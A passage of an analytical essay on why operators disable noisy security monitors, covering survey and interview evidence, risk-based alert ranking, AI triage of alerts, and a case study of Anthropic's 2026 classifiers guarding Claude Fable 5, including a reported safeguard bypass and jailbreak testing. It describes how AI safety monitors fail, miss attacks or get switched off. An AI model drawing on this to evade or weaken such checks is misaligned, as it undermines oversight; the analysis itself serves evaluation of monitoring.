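| Rejected outside rule sets | They were too noisy | Broad coverage of common threats |
| Changed single rules from blocking to alerting | They stopped legitimate traffic | Automatic blocking by those rules |
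| Changed the whole system from blocking to alerting | It caused delays and stopped legitimate traffic | All automatic blocking |

Operators can be quite casual about switching off a rule. One analyst said the team would turn off a rule "if it goes haywire, doesn't let us sleep at night". Sometimes operators have no better option, because each update to a commercial rule set, which can contain tens of thousands of rules, overwrites their edits. They can switch off a noisy rule but can't permanently rewrite it.

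Rejecting a whole rule set is harder to interpret. Four of the nine organisations used only rules they had written themselves, but they relied on other defences for the threats a commercial set would cover. They gave up coverage in one monitor, and the interviews don't show how much of it the other defences replaced.

Noise also affects which rules an operator switches on. At one organisation, engineers tried new rules on the networks of their biggest customers, and if a rule raised no alerts there, they treated it as probably well written. This test keeps noisy rules out, but it would also approve a rule that can never fire. A positive control, meaning an input that should trigger the rule, would expose that fault.

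Surveys suggest that operators commonly disable alerting features, although the questions are often vague. In CRITICALSTART's 2019 survey, 38% of respondents said their centre turned off high-volume alerting features when there was too much to process, 39% said it ignored certain categories of alerts, and 57% said they tuned features or thresholds. The survey had about 50 respondents, so the true share turning features off could easily be anywhere from 26% to 52%. CRITICALSTART also reported that this share had risen 11 points since 2018, but the rise could be chance if the earlier survey was equally small.

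Prophet Security's 2026 survey found that 40% of respondents had disabled a detection rule or considered it. That figure combines both groups, so the share that had disabled one could be far lower. The company's 2025 survey found that 57% of companies "suppress detection rules", which might include narrow exclusions. IT-Online reports that respondents in 2026 cited a lack of resources to investigate the alerts. The 2026 survey is therefore better evidence about overload than about distrust, because a centre short of staff could disable a rule whose alerts were mostly true.

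In the same survey, 60% of respondents reported that, at least once, they had left an alert uninvestigated that later became a serious incident. This figure doesn't measure how often that happened. The respondents were also judging in hindsight, once they knew which alert had mattered.

Operators remove some rules because they are old rather than noisy. Of seven interviewed organisations that fitted their coverage to a particular network, five deleted rules for old threats once the network no longer seemed to need them. Deleting old rules can be a mistake. Teuwen and colleagues describe a rule for Zeus, an old family of malware, that engineers had last updated in 2014. It detects the odd web addresses that infected machines generate when they try to contact their controller, and it caught a different infection that generated similar addresses. The rule raised so few unnecessary alerts that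 deleting it would have saved analysts almost no time.

Interviewees described responding to false alarms by removing rules, rule sets or the monitor's ability to block, but none described switching off an entire monitor. Vermeer and colleagues interviewed only people who work on rules for a running monitor, so the study can't show how often organisations give up on monitoring altogether.

### Why some noisy detections survive

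Operators often tolerate false alarms when a miss would do serious harm. One interviewee would accept a rule with half its alerts false if it detected truly malicious behaviour early. Another said their team accepts extra noise from rules written in a hurry for severe, newly discovered threats. In the example monitor, 97% of alerts are false, so even a limit of 50% would be hard to meet.

An operator can estimate whether the extra catches are worth the work that false alarms create. The new path raises 75 false alarms for each additional catch. At five minutes each, that is 6.25 hours of work per catch, compared with 2.6 hours for the old monitor. Most operators would accept that much work to stop someone from building a weapon, but not to stop someone from breaking a minor rule of acceptable use. Anthropic decided in 2026 to keep broad classifiers running even though they blocked harmless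 requests, which fits this pattern.

The calculation assumes someone reads the alerts. If the team is already at its limit, the 6.25 hours must come from other work, perhaps from reading alerts that catch more harm per hour. An operator could then sensibly remove a path that would be worth keeping if the team were larger.

An operator may also have to keep a monitor running. An interviewee at a government centre said that the government decides what the centre has to do. Such a duty stops the operator from switching the monitor off, but analysts can still ignore its alerts, and an auditor who checked only that the monitor was running would miss this.

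Operators can also make a noisy rule "informational" instead of switching it off. Its alerts then don't start an investigation, but an analyst can consult them when another alert does. At the centre that Teuwen and colleagues studied, about 9,000 of the 290,000 rules were informational. A noisy rule can still be useful in this role, although it can no longer catch an attack on its own.

### Ranking alerts instead of deleting them

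If analysts can read only some of the alerts, the operator can rank them by how likely they are to be true instead of deleting rules. In risk-based alerting, software scores alerts partly by what else happened around the same time. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing traffic may each be harmless. If all three occur on one computer on the same day, they could mean malware is stealing data.

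Companies that use the method report large gains, such as an 80% reduction in alerts, but Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, found no earlier systematic test. They scored each alert from 0 to 1 on five features and took a weighted average. Analysts would then read the alerts from the top of the list until they ran out of time. These are the features and the average of the weights that worked best on each dataset:

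| Feature | What raises the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Several different rules fire on the same machine at about the same time | 44% |
| Accumulation | Many alerts arrive from the same machine in about a minute | 24% |
| Severity | The rule's author rated the threat as severe | 12% |
| Rarity | This type of alert is unusual | 10% |
| Irregularity | The alerts do not follow a regular schedule | 10% |

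The method was tested on eight sets of labelled alerts, with the weights for each set chosen using the other seven. The main measure was AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A random order scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Risk-based ranking averaged 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone, although severity did better on two sets.

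The gain was largest where true alerts were rare. Suppose analysts can read only the top tenth of the list:

| Dataset | True alerts | False alerts | True alerts in the top tenth, by severity | True alerts in the top tenth, by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated small company | 44 | 9,142 | 28.6 | 43 |
| Simulated corporate network | 51 | 1,768 | 7.7 | 50 |

In the small company, the top tenth is about 919 alerts, and analysts would still read around 20 false alerts for each true one, compared with about 208 without the ranking. Reading only a tenth of the list can never improve precision by more than a factor of ten. About 0.5% of the alerts in this dataset were true, compared with about 0.01% at the real centre that Yang and colleagues studied. Even a perfect ranking would therefore leave the top tenth of that centre's queue mostly false.

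The method's best results also require delaying the main feature by about half an hour, because Uetz and colleagues scored each alert using others that arrived before and after it. When they used only earlier alerts, the average AUROC fell to 0.75, barely better than severity. They call this drop manageable for centres that need an immediate ranking. But a monitor that has to block an action before it happens can't wait for later alerts, so it would lose most of the advantage over severity.

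Only one of the eight datasets recorded the ordinary activity of a real company, and its attack was staged. The attacks were mostly long, multi-step intrusions, which suit a method that looks for several different alerts on one machine. An attack that triggers a single rule once could end up near the bottom of the ranking. Attackers could also leave long gaps between steps to avoid detection, though Uetz and colleagues point out that one step often triggers several rules at once.

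The paper doesn't test whether analysts catch more attacks or feel less tired when they use the ranking. Analysts who distrust it might keep checking the low-ranked alerts and save no time. If they trust it, they may never read the bottom of the list, and a true alert there would go unnoticed until something goes wrong, just as if it had been deleted. Ranking still has an advantage over deletion, because the alert remains on record and its score can rise when related alerts arrive.

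### Letting AI read the alerts first

AI triage lowers the cost of an alert by having a language model investigate it before a person does. Eilertsen and colleagues built a system in which a model goes through the following steps:

1. It receives the alert and a summary of the network logs.
2. It chooses up to four prepared searches, can write one more, and picks keywords to look for in other logs.
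3. It summarises the results.
4. It gives a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or asks for one more round of searches.

Each step uses a separate call to the model. The same model gave significantly more accurate verdicts with the system than without it. Each of the two commercial models in the test cost less than $10 for 100 runs, or less than ten cents per investigation. At that price, investigating the example path's 152 daily alerts would cost at most about $15, while an analyst would need almost 13 hours. The models, which included GPT-5-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were small and cheap even then, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable.

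The test does not show how many attacks such a system would miss, because it used two half-hour recordings from one simulated web server, one with an attack and one without. The researchers also invented the alert, which said only "Suspicious behaviour". Repeating the same two cases many times shows whether a model's verdict is consistent, but it reveals very little about other attacks.

Whether AI triage is worth using on a new detection depends on its miss rate. The example monitor raises 18 true alerts a day with its new path, two more than before. If the AI wrongly closed one true alert in nine, it would lose two a day and cancel the gain. To show that it wrongly closes fewer than 1%, an operator would need about 300 true alerts that the AI handled correctly, with no misses. At 18 a day, people would have to read every alert for 17 days to find that many.

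Checking a sample of the closed alerts is less work but can easily miss the errors. If the AI closes the 650 false alerts and two true ones, a random sample of 50 has only about a 15% chance of including either true one. A better check is whether the AI escalates known attacks that engineers send through the live monitor. These tests should include attacks that resemble ordinary work, which the AI is most likely to call benign.

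Crowley reports that 79% of operations centres use AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. A new tool can also add work at first. At one organisation in the study by Vermeer and colleagues, software meant to reduce the workload overloaded analysts who didn't know how to use it. A system that often answers "uncertain" could also overload analysts, who would then have to read both the alert and the AI's summary.

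### Which costs predict removal

False alarms have the clearest link to operators switching monitors off when they block work. Three of the nine organisations that Vermeer and colleagues studied blocked traffic automatically or had recently done so, and all three called false positives their greatest concern. One refused to use outside rule sets, one changed noisy rules to alert without blocking, and one stopped blocking altogether. A false block disrupts a customer's business before any analyst can correct it.

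Handling time is the next best predictor, and it depends on all alerts, not just false ones. Every interviewee judged rules by their total number of alerts, and the survey respondents who had disabled rules, or considered it, blamed a lack of resources. In Splunk's *State of Security 2025*, another vendor survey, 59% of respondents said they had too many alerts and 55% said they had too many false positives. Operators might therefore disable an accurate rule within a week if it reports hundreds of failed attacks a day, but keep a rule for years if it raises only one alert a month, even if every alert is false.

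Interruption probably matters most when alerts arrive in bursts. At one organisation, a vendor's new rule flagged all use of an outdated file-sharing protocol that many companies still relied on. One employee said the resulting flood of alerts "broke everything". Most interviewees considered such a flood the worst failure their centre could have, because it can stop the whole monitor from working. A daily average would hide this risk, since the example path's 150 false alarms are much easier to manage at six an hour than all at once at night.

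Distrust clearly changes how people respond in experiments, but there is little evidence that distrust alone leads operators to switch monitors off. One interviewee said that 99% of the known malicious addresses in commercial rules were out of date, and that free rule sets are never used or are disabled immediately. The interviewee also complained about the number of false alarms, so the interview doesn't show whether distrust or workload was the reason.

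This ranking is based mainly on 17 interviews, and no study has followed a large set of detections to see which ones operators later removed. It suggests that, with the same 150 false alarms, the risk of operators switching off the new path depends on what happens when it fires. If the path alerts analysts, the operator should watch the 12.5 hours of work and any bursts of alerts. If it blocks, that work may disappear, but up to 150 harmless users a day will be refused. Engineers can reduce the risk by giving alerting and blocking separate switches, so that an operator who can't accept the blocks can turn them off and keep the alerts.

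## A worked case: Anthropic's classifier changes in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic kept a set of blocking classifiers running through months of complaints, although operators seem least willing to keep a noisy monitor when its false alarms block people's work. The classifiers protect Claude Fable 5, which was the most capable model the company had offered to the public when it launched. Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5. When one of Fable 5's classifiers fires, a less capable model usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

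The company changed the safeguards at least four times in the three months after the launch:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Stated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with broad classifiers | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions |
| 11 June | A hidden safeguard becomes visible | Users see every fallback it causes |
| 30 June | A new classifier blocks one reported bypass | More harmless coding requests flagged |
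| 7 August | Anthropic retrains the biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 launches with revised cyber classifiers | About 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code |

The three numbers use three different measures, and none of them is a false-positive rate.

### A wide margin at launch

The launch classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. The biology classifier was especially broad. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but said at the launch that it was no longer certain this was enough. In one test, the new model outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful in gene therapy but could help someone design a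 dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, until it had a more precise classifier.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic later published four tiers of use:

| Tier | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until the company can limit access to trusted users |
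| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, incident response | Allow |

Security researchers soon complained. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute told CSO that his routine work on incident response, detection and forensics went to Opus 4.8. Secure coding and incident response are in the benign tier, so blocks on them were false positives by Anthropic's rule.

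The developer Osmani listed stranger cases, including code with a variable named "DNA" and a question about the model's favourite lobe-finned fish. Anthropic had deliberately rerouted most biology requests since the first day, although Osmani thought a government review in June had probably made the filter more sensitive. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes users who hit a block on their first message and names the research scientist Mike Famulare among those who complained. The headline is wrong because the 5% covers every kind of fallback, including correct ones.

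These accounts show which harmless requests the classifiers caught, but not how often, because people rarely post about requests that went through. The session average is also of little use to a specialist. If biologists and security workers accounted for 4% of sessions and all of those sessions fell back, the average could still be under 5%, and most other users would not notice a problem.

The launch announcement gives only the session figure for harmless requests, but much more evidence about attacks. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one.

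### Why Anthropic accepted the false alarms

Anthropic's reasoning, which it explained in August, was that a miss in biology could be catastrophic and that harmful work often looks like ordinary research. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Someone planning a weapon could describe the work in similar terms. The company also said that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Fortune (2026) reports that Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, acknowledged at the launch that the safeguards would block some benign requests at first.

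The fallback makes the argument about delay fairly strong. A biologist whose question goes to Opus 4.8 gets roughly the answer they would have got if Fable had not been released, while an accountant can use Fable months earlier. But Anthropic could also have opened verified access for biologists on launch day, instead of promising it to a small number of researchers in the following weeks.

The argument about catastrophe depends on how many harmful requests the wide margin stops that a narrower one would miss. A margin can be judged like any other addition to a monitor, by its false alarms per extra catch, but Anthropic has not published the number of false alarms or extra catches for Fable 5's margin. Preventing a biological attack with one extra catch would justify blocking an enormous number of homework questions, but blocking even the fish question would be unjustified if the margin caught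 nothing extra.

### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that gave users no notice when it acted. It covered some work on building frontier AI models, such as designing specialised chips. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to such questions. He quoted Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

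The 0.03% average also understates the effect on those organisations. If they produced 0.1% of all traffic and accounted for every intervention, the safeguard would affect 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send more requests than most customers, which would bring that figure down, but it would still be far above 0.03%.

Anthropic reversed the decision within days. Flagged requests now visibly fall back, as they do for biology and cybersecurity. The company had hidden the safeguard because an attacker who sees a block can rephrase the request until it goes through. A visible safeguard therefore has to be more robust, while a hidden one can be targeted more narrowly and catch fewer harmless requests. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, a forum post by frb, quotes the company's statement that hidden safeguards had let it launch quickly "with very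 few false positives". Anthropic called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, as Willison also quotes.

Users may be better off with the visible version even if it catches more harmless requests, because they know when it happens. When they see a fallback, they can reword the request, report the mistake or use another tool, whereas they may unknowingly build on a quietly weakened answer. Users also can't report false alarms that are hidden from them, so the operator has less evidence that false alarms are rare.

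This change concerned one safeguard with its own subject matter, so there was no obvious reason for verdicts on biology or cybersecurity to change.

### A classifier for one technique

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic said that less capable models could do everything in the Amazon report, and that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin. It nevertheless trained a new classifier against the technique, working closely with the government. The controls ended on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day.

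Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique, the new target, in over 99% of cases. It did not say how many cases it had tried. By the 3/*n* rule, an engineer would need about 300 attempts, all blocked, to be confident that fewer than 1% get through. The figure also covers only that technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks other methods.

Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no rate. Debugging is in the benign tier, so the change added false alarms on requests that the classifiers were not meant to flag.

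Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether it added a separate path, which would have preserved the existing detections, or retrained an existing classifier, which could have changed any verdict. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extremely strong. This is useful outside evidence, but it doesn't show how many earlier detections were lost, if any.

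By Anthropic's account, the new classifier mostly stops requests that were unlikely to do harm, so it could raise very many false alarms for each harmful request it catches. But a safety margin protects less if attackers know an easy way into it. The reported bypass had also left users without the model for 19 days, so some extra interruptions while debugging may have been a reasonable tradeoff for getting it back.

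### Retraining the biology classifier

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules for what it should block and allow, to exempt harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework should now mostly reach Fable, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to the newer Opus 5.

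Retraining a classifier can change how it handles content it already caught, so recall on that content needed a separate test. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. The word "generally" leaves open the possibility that the new classifier misses some content the old one caught, and the announcement gives no recall figure.

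The 85% can't fill this gap. Suppose the old classifier caused 10,000 biology fallbacks a day, and 20 of them were on truly harmful requests:

| Fallbacks a day | Old classifier | New one, if it keeps every catch | New one, if it loses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Other requests | 9,980 | 1,480 | 1,490 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

The total falls by 85% in both cases. A classifier that ignored a random 85% of its old alerts would show the same drop, but it would keep only about three of the 20 catches.

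If traffic stayed the same, the figure means that the new classifier causes 15% as many fallbacks as the old one. If more than 15% of the old fallbacks were on requests that Anthropic still wants to block, including dual-use research, the new classifier must be letting some of those through. The share may well have been below 15%, because the launch classifier blocked almost all biology questions and most people who ask about biology are not virologists. Anthropic could check by labelling a sample of the old fallbacks under the new rules.

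Anthropic also has the data for a replay test. Since June, it has kept traffic from Fable and Mythos for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. Running both classifiers on that traffic would show which harmless requests they classify differently. To check recall, engineers would need to run a non-inferiority test on a stored set of harmful requests.

Publishing the results by topic might show attackers where the classifier is weakest. A single total of what the classifier used to catch and now misses would reveal much less, so secrecy is not a strong reason to withhold that total.

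### Fable 5.1 and a change of rules

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, its next release, describes a two-stage cyber monitor like Constitutional Classifiers++, with a probe as its first stage. Anthropic also changed what the monitor should block. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. Anthropic had already made the same exception for Opus 5.

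Under the July tiers, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss was high-risk dual use, which the classifiers were supposed to block. The September rule allows it when the user has the source code, so the classifiers now deliberately allow some requests they used to catch. That decision is legitimate, but anyone replaying the old harmful cases would have to relabel these requests before counting lost detections, and should report how many they relabeled.

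The tests covered both sides of the new boundary:

| Test material | Desired result | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cyber requests of many kinds | Block | Fable 5.1 reached the top of the scale |
| Searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs | Block | The safeguards on another model, Sonnet 5, missed some |
| Searches for vulnerabilities in source code | Allow | Fable 5.1 blocked fewer than Fable 5 |
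| Purely defensive coding | Allow | Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 |

The second and third rows are somewhat like a matched pair, since a monitor that reacted to any mention of a vulnerability would fail the third. Sonnet 5's misses show that a monitor can fail the test on compiled programs.

Anthropic drew the vulnerability searches from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged, so the sample excludes any harmful search those probes missed. If similar probes form the first stage of the monitor, the test will overestimate recall. A language model also supplied the labels. The defensive coding sample came from users of the older models Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so it could include security workers who had stopped using Fable because of its false alarms. A sample of Fable's own traffic would have missed them and made the monitor look better.

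A top score on harmful requests is encouraging, but it proves less when the test has few examples. With 100 examples and no misses, the true miss rate could still be 3%. The same limit applies to an outside test by the security firm Gray Swan, which used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker got useful information on none of the harmful questions and two of the dual-use ones. In Anthropic's own automated attacks, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. These tests cover old recall better than anything in the earlier announcements, though "about as robust" has no stated margin.

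### The 60% figure

Kelly's *Claude Fable 5.1* quotes Anthropic telling Claude Code users to expect "an average of around 60% fewer interventions per session" from the cyber safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* calls this a 60% reduction in false positives, which is a different claim because interventions also include correct blocks.

Part of the 60% fall in interventions must come from the new rule. Suppose searches of source code had caused 30 of every 100 interventions. Allowing those searches would remove the 30 without making the classifier more accurate, and it would then have to avoid only 30 of the other 70 to reach a 60% fall. Anthropic's published account doesn't separate the effect of the new rule from that of better accuracy. An engineer could separate them by labelling both versions' blocks under the old rule and again under the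 new one.

Anthropic's use of the term "false positive" has also varied. In June and August, it counted harmless requests inside the safety margin as false positives. The September system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier isn't intended to block. That definition could exclude harmless requests inside the margin, because the company blocks them deliberately. Anthropic could then report fewer false positives while blocking just as many harmless requests.

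Fable 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that covers all three versions, says Fable can assist with routine cybersecurity tasks but users should expect high fallback rates. It gives no rates for 5.2. It also says false-positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and frontier AI development as of September. The biology rate is low partly because false positives are defined so that a block on a toxicologist's ordinary work counts as correct.

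### Who pays for a false alarm

After a fallback, the conversation stays on Opus, which gives weaker answers, until the user switches back. Even after that, the original request may trigger the classifier again because it is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never wrote can cause a block. When developers connect their own software to Fable, a blocked request stops unless they have set up a fallback.

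A false alarm can also cost the user money. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model produces any output, including those in biology, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It doesn't charge for such blocks in cybersecurity. Charging only where false alarms are rarest limits the unfairness, but a student can still be charged for a harmless biology question that the classifiers block.

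Blocked users can reword the request, accept the weaker model or apply for verified access. The Cyber Verification Program relaxes the cyber safeguards for approved security workers, but as of September it applied to Opus, and Mythos 5.1 was due to be added later. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals looser biology safeguards on several models, including Mythos. These programmes establish who is asking and with what authority, which a classifier can't determine from a conversation. They help a hospital laboratory more than a curious amateur, who may have no credentials to show.

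Anthropic also offers Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code and suggest patches without giving users direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that this carries much less risk, because a user who can receive only a patch or an alert has fewer ways to steer the model towards harm. A product like this could avoid many false alarms without enabling attackers to do more, though it helps only with the tasks it was built for.

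The last option for customers is to leave. Losing them does affect Anthropic, and according to Kelly the September release listed customer feedback on the safeguards among the things it addressed. But the effect is slow and indirect, whereas the whole model was suspended within days of its launch after one publicised bypass in June.

Customers also can't adjust the classifiers, and Anthropic can change them without changing the model. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that a test score obtained with the classifiers on can therefore go out of date. A business that relies on Fable would have to rerun its own harmless cases regularly to know whether the false alarms had changed.

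In a security operations centre, the people who handle false alarms work for the operator, which can switch off a noisy rule the same day. Fable's users cannot switch off a classifier, and although their complaints began in June, the main improvement came in August for biology and in September for defensive coding.
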